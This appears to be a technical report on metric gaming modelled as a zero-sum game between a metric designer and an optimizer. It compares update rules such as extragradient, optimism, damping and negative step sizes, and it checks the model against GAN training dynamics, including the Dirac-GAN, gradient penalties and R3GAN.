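The designer has to store old metrics and exploits in working order and keep running them. Testing each new metric against every saved exploit makes the total number of tests grow with the square of the pool's size. A full round-robin among 900 players requires about 400,000 pairings. Some developers keep only a few recent opponents to save resources. Oliehoek and colleagues mention Fictitious GAN, which kept only five past networks and so lost its convergence guarantee.

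A large pool also slows the designer's response to new exploits. Suppose that the designer loses 0.1 less on average under metric A than under metric B over 300 saved exploits, but loses 3 to a new exploit under A and nothing under B. If every entry has equal weight, the new exploit has to appear in the pool more than ten times before the designer drops A. With 3,000 saved exploits, it has to appear more than 100 times. Giving recent opponents a fixed share of the tests speeds up the response. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) used twelve opponents per test and drew eight of them from the hall of fame. But if the share of recent opponents is too large, the designer goes back to answering the latest exploit.

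The pool can also tie the metric too closely to its own history. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, call this "ossification" and cite further experiments by Nolfi and Floreano with more complex robots. Robots evolved with a hall of fame were better at beating their own ancestors, but they lost more often than they won against robots evolved without one.

Old opponents can become uninformative too. If every candidate metric catches an old exploit, testing against that exploit doesn't help the designer choose between them. If this is true of 80 of the 100 exploits in a pool, a test that draws ten at random will include two useful ones on average, and about one test in ten will include none. AlphaStar's weighting reduces this waste by favouring opponents that still win. Miconi and Channon suggest comparing candidates by how well they score against the same opponent, instead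 of only recording wins and losses. This still separates two metrics that both miss an exploit if one limits the damage more. The designer should keep old exploits that have stopped working, since a later metric may be vulnerable to them.

A good average can hide serious harm in individual rounds. In the first 30 rounds of fictitious play, the mean gaming gain was 0.93, slightly below the 1 from always using B, but the optimizer gained 3 in four of those rounds. If harm equals the square of the gaming gain, the mean harm was about 1.73, compared with 1 for always using B. A later improvement in the average does not compensate people whom the designer ranked or paid by a gamed metric in those rounds. The designer can avoid much of this harm by running the early rounds offline, with a red team or AI agents as the optimizer, as long as they find the same exploits that real optimizers would.

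## Choosing an update rule that makes the latest metric settle

A pool of past metrics protects a designer who draws from it at random and hides the draw. A benchmark maintainer who has to publish one scoring rule can't do this, and needs the latest metric itself to approach equilibrium. The latest metric doesn't approach equilibrium under plain gradient descent-ascent, because each player responds to the opponent's current strategy while the opponent is already changing it. Small changes to the update rule can correct for this, although some work only if both sides adopt them.

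A designer who knew that the exploits earn 3 and 1 could compute $p = 1/4$ and publish a blend with that weight on A, without using any of these rules. Update rules are for designers who have to find the right blend from experience.

As before, $x$ and $y$ are the players' distances from equilibrium and the step size is $\eta = 0.025$, so one round of simultaneous GDA multiplies the distance by about 1.005. The results below for the two-metric example were calculated for this report from the update formulas. They hold as long as play stays away from the edges.

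### Looking ahead before moving

In the *extragradient* method, each player takes a trial step, observes the gradient there, returns to the starting point and takes the real step with the trial gradient. In the example the trial step gives

$$\hat x = x_t - 4\eta\,y_t, \qquad \hat y = y_t + 4\eta\,x_t,$$

and the real step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 4\eta\,\hat y = (1-16\eta^2)\,x_t - 4\eta\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 4\eta\,\hat x = (1-16\eta^2)\,y_t + 4\eta\,x_t.$$

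If the designer is overusing A, the trial step shows that the optimizer is about to game A more, so the designer cuts A slightly further than under GDA. This is the source of the extra $-16\eta^2x_t$. Squaring and adding the two updates, as for GDA, gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2 = \left(1-16\eta^2+256\eta^4\right)\left(x_t^2+y_t^2\right).$$

At $\eta = 0.025$ the factor is 0.9901, so the distance shrinks by a factor of about 0.995 per round. Play still completes a turn about every 62 rounds, but it now spirals inward, and the distance takes 463 rounds to fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

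Larger steps make play converge much faster, up to a point. At $\eta = 0.177$ the same progress takes 16 rounds, but at 0.25 play no longer converges. For general gains $a$ and $b$, the condition for convergence is $\eta(a+b) < 1$, so a designer who doesn't know how much the exploits earn has to keep the steps small.

It also helps to make the trial step larger than the real one. In *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) study a form of multiplicative weights with a very large trial step, close to a best response, and a small real one. They prove that it converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium if the real step is small enough. In the two-metric example, a trial step five times as large as the real one multiplies the distance to equilibrium by 0.955 each round, so it needs about 50 rounds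 instead of 463. But the paper also shows that the rule doesn't guarantee low regret, so a designer who uses it loses the protection low regret offers against an optimizer who plays some other way.

In a metric contest, a trial step could be a draft metric that the designer publishes, tests for a round and withdraws. Each revision then takes two rounds, and the trial is useful only if the optimizers respond to the draft as they would to the real metric. But they may hide a good exploit until the designer commits to a metric.

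### Extrapolating from the last two rounds

*Optimistic* updates avoid the trial round. As Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, explain, optimistic mirror descent (a broader family that includes the rule below) reuses the previous round's gradient where extragradient would take a second sample. Each player assumes that the opponent's latest change will continue:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 4\eta\,(2y_t - y_{t-1}), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 4\eta\,(2x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

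Because the rule uses two past rounds, its behaviour depends on the roots of a quadratic equation. The larger root has size

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{1-64\eta^2}\right)},$$

which is 0.9949 at $\eta = 0.025$. Optimism is therefore about as fast as extragradient per round and needs half as many observations. It tolerates a smaller range of steps, up to about 0.144 instead of 0.25.

Extrapolation also amplifies noise. If the designer estimates $q$ from a sample of submissions each round, with independent errors, then $2q_t - q_{t-1}$ has five times the error variance of $q_t$. In *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization*, Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025) note that optimistic and extragradient methods can lose last-iterate convergence when players must estimate the gradient from data, and cite an experiment in which this happened.

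### Damping towards an anchor

*Damping* adds a pull towards a fixed strategy, the anchor. It is the curvature penalty discussed earlier, except that the players now impose it on themselves as part of the update rule. With damping of strength 1 towards an even split, the designer's update becomes

$$p_{t+1} = p_t - \eta\,(4q_t - 1) - \eta\left(p_t - \tfrac12\right).$$

If the optimizer does the same, play converges quickly, but not to the equilibrium. Its distance from the limit shrinks by a factor of 0.980 per round. Setting both changes to zero gives the limit, $p \approx 0.206$ and $q \approx 0.324$. An optimizer who responds fully to that $p$ gains 0.794, compared with 0.75 at the equilibrium.

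Abe and colleagues found that damping only one player avoids this bias for that player. Suppose that the designer uses damping and the optimizer takes plain gradient steps. The optimizer then keeps moving until both exploits pay the same, which happens only at $p = 1/4$, so play can't settle anywhere else. The optimizer's mix takes up the whole bias. It settles at $q = 0.3125$, where A loses 0.25 more than B and this difference exactly balances the designer's pull towards an even split. To find the rate, measure $y$ from its new resting point. One round then multiplies the pair by

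$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.975 & -0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are complex and its determinant is 0.985, so each round multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{0.985}$, or about 0.9925, on average. Reducing the distance from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 305 rounds.

This works because the designer's worst-case loss, $\max(3p,\,1-p)$, has a sharp corner at $p = 1/4$. To the right of the corner, the loss rises with slope 3, while the pull towards an even split has slope $-1/4$ times the damping strength. The minimum therefore stays exactly at the corner as long as the strength is below 12. Abe and colleagues prove that every zero-sum payoff table has such a threshold, though its value depends on the game. In a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors with only one player damped, that player found the equilibrium exactly. When both players were damped with the same strength of 1.5, play settled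 far from the equilibrium, and with plain GDA it circled.

The threshold can be very small, and a designer who doesn't know the payoffs can't compute it. Abe and colleagues therefore propose starting with strong damping and halving it until the duality gap is small enough. Their method also gives the exact strategy of only one player, but a designer seldom needs the optimizer's strategy.

Moving the anchor removes the bias for both sides. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) let play settle, make the resulting strategies the new anchors, and repeat. They prove that this sequence converges to the original equilibrium. They measure distance from the anchor by relative entropy, but the squared distance used here behaves similarly. If both players in the example start with even splits as anchors, the successive resting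 points are 0.086, 0.021 and 0.005 from equilibrium, each about a quarter of the previous distance. If only the designer uses damping, moving the anchor once, to $p = 1/4$, brings the optimizer to $q = 1/4$ too.

### Stepping backwards on purpose

Shugart and Altschuler's negative step sizes leave GDA itself unchanged. In one round the designer takes a normal step while the optimizer moves the wrong way, towards the exploit that pays less, and in the next round they swap roles. In the example, starting from $(x,y)$,

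$$(x,\;y)\;\to\;(x-4\eta y,\;\;y-4\eta x)\;\to\;\left((1-16\eta^2)\,x,\;\;(1-16\eta^2)\,y\right).$$

The forward and backward moves cancel, leaving only the second-order terms, which point straight at the equilibrium. At $\eta = 0.025$, each pair of rounds multiplies the distance to equilibrium by 0.99, or about 0.995 per round, the same rate as extragradient. Viewed every second round, play moves in a straight line towards the equilibrium, but in between the distance can rise by up to 10%.

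Shugart and Altschuler show that with well-chosen variation in step size, this rule is as fast on bilinear and quadratic problems as any method that uses only gradients. This step-size schedule fails when the gradients aren't linear, so they propose a version that randomly chooses which player steps back. On convex-concave problems, where the payoff never curves downward in the minimizer's strategy or upward in the maximizer's, that version's guarantee covers the best round so far, but not necessarily the latest. A designer would then have to work out which past metric was best.

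### When only the designer changes its rule

Spammers and benchmark competitors have no reason to adopt an update rule just because it helps the designer, and they won't game the less profitable metric every second round. The table gives the average factor by which the distance changes per round in the example, with both sides using $\eta = 0.025$. Factors below 1 mean that play settles. In the last two columns, the optimizer takes plain gradient steps.

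| Rule | Both sides, at once | Designer alone, at once | Designer alone, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GDA | 1.0050 | 1.0050 | 1.0000 |
| Extragradient | 0.9950 | 1.0000 | 0.9950 |
| Extragradient, trial step five times larger | 0.9552 | 0.9798 | 0.9747 |
| Optimism | 0.9949 | 1.00005 | 0.9950 |
| Damping, strength 1 | 0.9801 (biased) | 0.9925 | 0.9874 |
| Negative steps | 0.9950 | 1.0050 | reaches the edge |

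If both sides move at once, optimism by the designer alone cancels the growth of 0.5% per round to second order in the step size. The distance still grows by about 0.005% per round, so play that starts at a distance of 0.1 takes about 18,000 rounds to reach 0.25, compared with 184 for plain GDA. An ordinary extragradient step by the designer alone has much the same effect. It only lets the designer respond to the optimizer's next move, as taking turns does, so play stays on a closed orbit.

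If the two sides already take turns, the same optimism is enough to make play settle. Taking turns removes the outward drift, so the optimistic correction, which would otherwise only cancel that drift, pulls play inward. Many real contests already have this structure, because the designer publishes a revision and the optimizers then respond. In these contests, the designer only has to react to where gaming is heading instead of where it was last round.

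The oversized trial step works alone in either order. The designer's update becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 4\eta\,(y_t + 4\xi\,x_t),$$

where $\xi$ is the trial step. The last term acts like damping, except that its anchor is the unknown equilibrium itself, so it causes no bias. To use it, the designer must know how much more one exploit would pay than the other under the current mix, since that difference is $4x_t$. A red team could measure it. In effect, the designer assumes that optimizers will respond more strongly than they really do.

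Negative steps are dangerous if only the designer uses them. If the designer alternates forward and backward steps while the optimizer always steps forward, $x$ grows by 1% every two rounds and never changes sign. Starting from $p = 0.35$ and $q = 0.25$, by round 74 the optimizer always games A, the designer still uses A 39% of the time, and the gaming gain is about 1.18.

A designer with more information can steer the optimizer. Dinh, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2020), in *Last Round Convergence and No-Instant Regret in Repeated Games with Asymmetric Information*, consider a player who knows the payoff table and observes the opponent's strategy after each round. In odd rounds this player uses the equilibrium mix. In the example, this leaves the optimizer indifferent, so $q$ does not change and the designer knows it exactly. In even rounds the player moves slightly away from equilibrium, in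 the direction that draws the opponent back. Dinh and colleagues prove that play converges against several common learning rules, including multiplicative weights.

Suppose the designer uses $x = -y$ in the even rounds, a simplification of Dinh and colleagues' rule. Each pair of rounds then reduces the optimizer's distance from equilibrium by 10%, so 44 rounds take it from 0.1 to 0.01, and the designer loses slightly less than 0.75 on average over those rounds. Staying at $p = 1/4$ would also settle the metric, but as Dinh and colleagues point out, a player who does that gives up the chance to profit from the opponent's mistakes.

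These calculations assume that the optimizer moves in small steps. If it instead sees the mix and responds fully, the designer may need no remedy. With plain gradient steps, $p$ falls by 0.075 whenever it is above 1/4 and the optimizer games A, and rises by 0.025 when it is below 1/4 and the optimizer games B. Starting from 0.26, $p$ cycles through 0.26, 0.185, 0.21 and 0.235, and the designer loses about 0.79 on average. Smaller steps bring both the mix and the loss closer to equilibrium, whereas against a gradual optimizer they would only slow the spiral.

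### How fast the last iterate can converge

In the example, every rule that works reduces the distance by a constant factor each round, which is called linear convergence. The factor depends on the payoffs. If the exploits earned 0.3 and 0.1 instead of 3 and 1, extragradient with the same step size would need about 46,000 rounds instead of 463. The designer could fix this with larger steps, but a contest with many metrics may have both large and tiny payoff differences, and steps small enough for the large ones make very slow progress on the tiny ones.

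Theorists therefore also look for rates that hold for every game of a given size. By this measure, the last iterate can converge more slowly than the average, as Golowich and colleagues proved in 2020 for extragradient on smooth convex-concave problems. Fiegel and colleagues give a rate of $1/T$ for the average under extragradient, while Fasoulakis and colleagues put the best last-iterate rate for all zero-sum tables at $1/\sqrt{T}$. This limit can't apply to every method, since Hait and colleagues list several papers that reach $1/T$ for the last iterate when the players see full gradients.

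Long memory is one reason for slow convergence. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, cite a 2024 lower bound by Cai and colleagues, which shows that rules that keep all past regrets can't have a last-iterate convergence rate that holds for every game. Such a rate requires what Cai and colleagues call *forgetful* algorithms.

A variant of the two-metric example shows why. Suppose the optimizer games A for 100 rounds and then switches to B. A designer who takes gradient steps from $p = 0.25$ and stops at the edge is at $p = 0$ by then. After the switch, $p$ rises by 0.025 per round and is back at 0.25 after ten rounds. A designer who instead adds up the whole record has a running total of −7.25 by then and needs 290 rounds to bring it back to zero. During those rounds the designer uses only B and loses 1 per round.

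The delay comes from adding up old losses as if they described the optimizer's current behaviour. Keeping old exploits as tests for new metrics doesn't cause this delay, so the designer can still do that.

But a rule with a long memory can still converge in a particular game. Li and Huang study a version of regret matching, a rule that favours options in proportion to how much better they would have done. Their version keeps the full record but divides it by its own length, which adjusts the step size automatically. They prove that its last iterate converges to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum table. They also derive a linear rate that applies near a unique equilibrium if the final step size isn't too large for the payoffs. They could compute the limit precisely in 184 of their 216 random games, and this condition held in all 184. The rate still depends on the game, as the lower bound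 requires.

### When the designer sees scores but not behaviour

The rules so far use gradients, which a designer can't compute without knowing how the unused metrics would have done. When each side sees only the result of the option it used (*bandit feedback*), the average can still converge at the earlier $T^{-1/2}$ rate. But Fiegel and colleagues prove that if neither side sees what the other did, the duality gap of the last iterate can't reliably shrink faster than $T^{-1/4}$. Reducing the gap to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds at the faster rate and 10,000 times as many at the slower one.

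Their proof uses a game with two options per player. If we treat the game as a metric contest, each cell below gives the probability that the designer loses 1.

| | Optimizer uses exploit 1 | Optimizer uses exploit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Designer uses metric 1 | $2/3-\varepsilon$ | $1/3+\varepsilon$ |
| Designer uses metric 2 | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

The optimizer's equilibrium mix is half and half, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. In equilibrium the designer uses metric 1 with probability $1/(2-6\varepsilon)$, so the designer has to learn $\varepsilon$. But if the optimizer plays its equilibrium mix, both metrics give the designer an average loss of exactly 1/2, and the designer's losses contain no information about $\varepsilon$. The designer can learn $\varepsilon$ only when the optimizer deviates from equilibrium, and convergence requires the optimizer to deviate less and less.

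The exponent follows from this conflict. If the optimizer is a distance $\delta_t$ from its equilibrium mix in round $t$, that round adds evidence in proportion to $(\delta_t\varepsilon)^2$, and the designer can detect $\varepsilon$ only when the total reaches a certain constant. With a fixed $\delta$ the total is proportional to $T\varepsilon^2$, so the designer can detect an $\varepsilon$ of about $T^{-1/2}$. If the distance must instead shrink as $t^{-r}$, the total grows as $T^{1-2r}\varepsilon^2$, and the smallest detectable $\varepsilon$ is about $T^{-(1-2r)/2}$. Both players' errors have to shrink at the same rate, so

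$$r = \frac{1-2r}{2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r = \frac14.$$

The limit is slightly better for the expected gap, at $T^{-1/3}$, because a few bad rounds are then acceptable. In a scheme by Fiegel and colleagues, both players explore in the same randomly chosen rounds and use their best estimates in the others. If they explore with probability $t^{-1/3}$ in round $t$, they collect about $T^{2/3}$ rounds of useful data, enough to estimate the equilibrium to within about $T^{-1/3}$.

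Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) showed in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* that players can reach the $T^{-1/4}$ limit with high probability. The log-barrier is a penalty that rises steeply as the probability of any option approaches zero, so the players never completely stop trying an option. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Zhang (2026) extended the rate to games in which each round's choices also affect the next round's situation, provided that play keeps returning to every situation.

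Seeing the opponent's actions removes most of the disadvantage. Hait and colleagues give a rule for this case whose last iterate converges at nearly $T^{-1/2}$ with high probability. Each side uses the observed pairs of actions to estimate the payoff table, solves the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty, and plays the resulting mixed strategy for twice as many rounds as the previous one, so it revises its strategy only about ten times in the first 1,000 rounds. The players still have to try some bad options, because judging a pair of strategies requires knowing how well each side could do by changing its strategy.

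A designer who records only scores can therefore expect slow progress, even if the optimizers use a learning rule designed to converge. Inspecting each submission and recording which exploit it used, if any, would bring progress closer to the faster rate. In the two-metric example, the designer could then estimate separately how much each exploit earns under each metric. The designer should also keep using every metric occasionally, because without data on an old metric, the designer can't tell whether it has become safe.

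Scores alone may be even less informative than bandit feedback, which assumes that the designer observes the loss from gaming under the metric they used. A high score can come from an exploit or from good work, so unless the designer audits some submissions, they don't know that loss, and none of these rates applies.

How much the difference between the $T^{-1/4}$ and $T^{-1/2}$ rates matters depends on what counts as a round. A designer who draws a metric for each submission may have thousands of rounds a month. A designer who publishes one metric and revises it twice a year will never have enough rounds for the difference to matter much, and will learn more from a red team working offline.

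### When the payoff isn't convex-concave

The guarantees above rely on convex-concave payoffs. A payoff table with mixed strategies always meets this condition, but a contest may not if, for example, an exploit becomes more profitable the more the optimizer specializes in it. Suppose that specializing in either exploit pays a small bonus up to a point, so that the payoff in the two-metric example becomes

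$$f = \tfrac34 + 4xy + \tfrac12y^2 - \frac{y^4}{0.09}.$$

Both gradients are zero only at $x = y = 0$, and that point is no longer an equilibrium. If the designer stays at $p = 1/4$, the optimizer gains by moving towards either exploit. So the players have no pair of mixes at which to settle. Under continuous adjustment, the squared distance from the centre changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(x^2+y^2\right) = 2y^2 - \frac{2y^4}{0.0225}.$$

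Near the centre the first term is larger and play moves outward, while further out the second term pushes it back. The two terms balance over a full turn at a distance of about 0.17 from the centre, and play from either side approaches a loop there. Extragradient doesn't solve the problem, because with $\eta = 0.025$ each round close to the centre increases the distance by about 0.8% on average.

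Many algorithms can get stuck in loops of this kind. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher proved in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* that a wide class of methods can converge, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, to sets that contain no point where both gradients are zero. A designer who sees play settle into a regular pattern therefore can't infer that the pattern contains an equilibrium.

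A better update rule can't always make play settle, because some games have no acceptable place to stop. In *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, Letcher constructed a smooth two-player game with zero-sum interactions in which the only point with zero gradients is the worst choice nearby for both players. Any rule that avoids such points never settles in this game.

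Damping can make play settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. In the modified example, damping of strength 2 towards $p = 1/4$ holds play at the centre, even though the optimizer could do better elsewhere. The designer can check for this by freezing the metric for a while. At a true equilibrium the optimizer would gain nothing by moving, but here it would soon start to specialize in one of the exploits. The frozen metric, $p = 1/4$, would still have the lowest worst-case loss, about 0.756.

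## Checking the model against GAN training

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The *generator* turns random noise into imitations of real data, usually images, and the *discriminator* learns to tell the imitations from the real data. So the discriminator is a metric that changes in every round, and the generator optimizes against it. GANs are a good test of the minimax model because researchers can record both players' exact strategies, which they can rarely do with spammers or benchmark competitors.

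Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, write the payoff as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[f(D(G(z)))\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[f(-D(x))\bigr], \qquad f(t) = -\log\left(1+e^{-t}\right).$$

Here $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from noise $z$, $x$ is a real image, and a high score $D$ means an image looks fake. The discriminator raises $L$ and the generator lowers it, so $-L$ corresponds to the gaming gain, up to a constant.

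The GAN equilibrium is better than the one in the two-metric example, where the optimizer still games the metric. If both networks are flexible enough, the generator reproduces the real data exactly at equilibrium, and the discriminator gives all of it a score of 0. This corresponds to an optimizer that does honest work, leaving no gaming for the metric to detect.

### A GAN with one parameter on each side

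Mescheder and colleagues' *Dirac-GAN* reduces this contest to two numbers. All the real data lie at the point 0, the generator puts all its output at the point $\theta$, and the discriminator scores a point $x$ as $D(x) = \psi x$. The payoff becomes $f(\psi\theta) + f(0)$, and the only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$. If both players adjust continuously by following their gradients,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\psi f'(\psi\theta), \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = \theta f'(\psi\theta).$$

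As in the two-metric example, the squared distance from equilibrium, $\theta^2+\psi^2$, stays constant, so $\theta$ and $\psi$ move in a circle around the equilibrium from any starting point. Since $f'(0) = 1/2$, the eigenvalue test gives $\pm\tfrac12 i$, which lie on the imaginary axis.

Suppose the generator starts to the right of the data. The discriminator's slope $\psi$ rises, so that points on the right look more fake, and the generator moves left. But the slope is steepest when the generator reaches the data, so the generator overshoots. The slope then reverses, and the same thing happens on the other side. Even a generator that starts on the data moves away if the slope isn't zero.

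Separate rounds behave much as they did in the two-metric example. With simultaneous updates, the distance from equilibrium grows at every step size. With a step size of 0.1, a turn near the equilibrium takes about 126 rounds and increases the distance by 17%. With alternating updates, Mescheder and colleagues saw stable cycles. Several popular remedies failed on the Dirac-GAN:

- Giving the discriminator more updates per generator update leaves the eigenvalues on or outside the boundary between growth and decay.
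- Giving the discriminator a faster learning rate didn't help either.
- The Wasserstein GAN, which limits the discriminator's slope and replaces $f$ with a linear function, doesn't generally converge with a fixed number of discriminator updates. It does converge if the discriminator trains to completion before each generator update.

A common variant of the generator's loss, the *non-saturating* loss, does converge under continuous adjustment, but extremely slowly.

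The Dirac-GAN doesn't represent every GAN. Mescheder and colleagues cite a proof by Nagarajan and Kolter that ordinary gradient training converges near equilibrium, under suitable assumptions, when the data are spread smoothly over the space. Natural images probably occupy only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. As in the Dirac-GAN, nothing forces the discriminator's slope to zero in the directions that lead out of this part. If the data fill a narrow band around such a region, training can converge, but only with very small steps, because the eigenvalues are close to the imaginary axis.

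### Damping only the metric

A *zero-centred gradient penalty* makes the discriminator pay for having a steep slope. In the Dirac-GAN, we subtract $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ from the discriminator's objective, which adds $-\gamma\psi$ to its speed and leaves the generator's rule unchanged. With the sign convention used earlier, where a positive real part attracts play, the eigenvalues become

$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-\frac14}.$$

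Any positive $\gamma$ makes the equilibrium attract nearby play.

| Penalty $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Long-run decay rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pm 0.5i$ | 0 |
| 0.2 | $0.1 \pm 0.49i$ | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 (twice) | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.064 and 3.94 | 0.064 |

At $\gamma = 1$ the rotation disappears and convergence is fastest. A much stronger penalty makes the discriminator so flat that it gives the generator little guidance.

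This is the one-sided damping from the previous section, but without its bias, because the right anchor is known beforehand. A discriminator facing perfect imitations should be flat, with a slope of 0. The choice of anchor matters here too. WGAN-GP, a widely used version of the Wasserstein GAN, penalizes slopes that differ from 1, and Mescheder and colleagues found that it doesn't converge on the Dirac-GAN.

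For full-sized networks, they propose two penalties:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\,\|\nabla D(x)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\,\|\nabla D(x)\|^2.$$

The penalty $R_1$ flattens the discriminator around real images, and $R_2$ flattens it around generated ones. With either penalty and small enough steps, both simultaneous and alternating training provably converge if they start close enough to equilibrium. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the real data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from it, along with some smoothness conditions.

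A metric designer could apply the idea behind $R_1$ by choosing a metric whose score hardly changes when someone slightly alters a submission known to be good. An optimizer already doing good work would then have no reason to move away from it. The designer would need a collection of such submissions, like the real images used to train a GAN.

Mescheder and colleagues also tested the penalties in practice. On four simple two-dimensional datasets with six network designs, $R_1$ and $R_2$ did only slightly better than training without a penalty. On large image datasets, unpenalized training quickly failed, while training with $R_1$ was stable. But the failure was *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of images, so it isn't direct evidence of circling.

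### Whether real GANs rotate

Berard and colleagues looked for rotation in GANs trained on actual data. Computing all the eigenvalues for a large network is too expensive, so they also used a cheaper measure, the *path-angle*. They drew a straight line from the networks' parameters early in training, $\omega$, to those late in training, $\omega'$, and computed the joint gradient $v_\alpha$ at points along it:

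$$c(\alpha) = \frac{\langle \omega'-\omega,\; v_\alpha\rangle}{\|\omega'-\omega\|\,\|v_\alpha\|}, \qquad v_\alpha = v\bigl(\alpha\omega' + (1-\alpha)\omega\bigr).$$

The quantity $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the line and the gradient. If the final point only attracts, the gradient runs along the line, and $c$ quickly changes sign as $\alpha$ passes 1. If play only rotates around the final point, the gradient is perpendicular to the line and $c$ is close to zero, except for a bump near $\alpha = 1$ that appears because training ends slightly off the centre. A mixture of attraction and rotation produces both a sign change and a bump.

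They tested the non-saturating GAN and WGAN-GP on three datasets: 10,000 points from a mixture of two bell curves, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. On the mixture, they used extragradient with all the data in every step, after ordinary gradient descent gave unstable results. On the images, they used Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, and ExtraAdam, which adds an extragradient step.

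The bump appeared with both losses on all three datasets, and the computed eigenvalues had large imaginary parts. On the image datasets, the path-angle also changed sign, so there was attraction as well as rotation. This supports the Dirac-GAN's account of rotation near an equilibrium, but not its prediction of endless circling. In most cases training had reached a stable point, and play starting nearby would spiral towards it. The path-angle also describes the gradients along a line that training didn't follow, so it can't show how many turns the networks made, if any.

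Rosca and colleagues report that regularizers designed to cancel the harmful drift from finite steps greatly improve GANs trained with simultaneous updates. So the outward drift calculated for the two-metric example seems to matter in networks with many parameters too.

Berard and colleagues found that the stable points weren't equilibria. The generator always ended at a saddle point of its own loss instead of a minimum, so it could have lowered that loss further with the discriminator held fixed. With the non-saturating loss on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was at a saddle point too. The generators still produced good images, so a GAN may not need to reach an equilibrium to be useful.

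### Why a local guarantee didn't prevent early divergence

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues returned to the stability problem with newer networks in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (2025). Their model, R3GAN, combines $R_1$ and $R_2$ with a *relativistic* loss, in which the discriminator compares each generated image with a real one instead of scoring the two separately:

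$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,x}\bigl[f\bigl(D(G(z)) - D(x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

They prove that this loss also converges near equilibrium with either penalty, and that it doesn't always converge without one.

They first tested the loss on StackedMNIST, a dataset of images that combine digits in 1,000 equally common ways, or modes. They used a separate classifier to count how many modes the generator could produce.

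| Loss | Penalties | Modes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | $R_1$ | diverged |
| Relativistic | $R_1$ | diverged |
| Classic | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 |
| Relativistic | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 |

Training with $R_1$ alone is guaranteed in theory to converge near equilibrium, yet both runs with $R_1$ alone soon diverged. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 didn't help. Huang and colleagues point out that a new generator is very unlikely to be near equilibrium. Its images look nothing like the real ones, so $R_1$, which penalizes the discriminator's slope at real images, does little to control the slope around generated ones. In the failed runs, the slope around generated images grew without limit, and $R_2$ penalizes that slope directly.

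The Dirac-GAN can't show this failure because its discriminator is a straight line. A line that is flat at the real data is flat everywhere, so $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the same penalty. A neural network, however, can be flat around real images and extremely steep elsewhere. A metric designer who checks a new metric only on good submissions faces the same risk, because the metric may behave badly on the poor or strange ones that arrive first.

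$R_1$ has worked with other networks. Mescheder and colleagues trained large image generators with it, and Huang and colleagues themselves found that training was stable when they used it with a simplified version of StyleGAN2, an established image generator. The failures on StackedMNIST came from one small network design without normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network.

R3GAN also did well on FFHQ-256, a set of face photographs. Image quality there is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. The new loss accounts for little of the improvement. In shorter runs, simplifying StyleGAN2 raised its FID from 7.52 to 12.46, and the new loss lowered it only to 11.65. Changes to the network then lowered it to 7.05, and longer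 training and tuning produced the final result. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made it possible to modernize the network, but the FID scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

### Mode collapse and cycling

Mode collapse, in which the generator fails to produce some modes of the data, is a different problem from cycling, which is a pattern in how the generator changes during training. On StackedMNIST, training with the classic loss and both penalties was stable, but the generator still missed 307 of the 1,000 modes, which shows that a GAN can have mode collapse without diverging.

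Huang and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator's decision boundary. If a single boundary separates all real images from all generated ones, the generator can succeed by moving all its output just across it, without covering all the real data. The relativistic loss compares generated images with particular real ones, so it keeps a boundary near each real image. They cite Sun and colleagues, who showed that the classic loss has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind, while the relativistic loss has none.

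Mode collapse and cycling can also occur together. A generator trained only to maximize the discriminator's score does best against a fixed discriminator by always producing the highest-scoring image. Once the discriminator learns to reject that image, the generator can switch to another. Each saved version of the generator then looks collapsed, even though the generator covers many modes over time.

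To tell cycling from collapse, a researcher can compare the modes covered by generators saved at different points in training. If different modes are missing at different times and old ones return, the generator is cycling, and drawing samples from several saved versions would cover more modes. If the same modes are always missing, the generator has collapsed, and using saved versions won't recover them. The count of 693 doesn't show whether the missing modes ever appeared during training.

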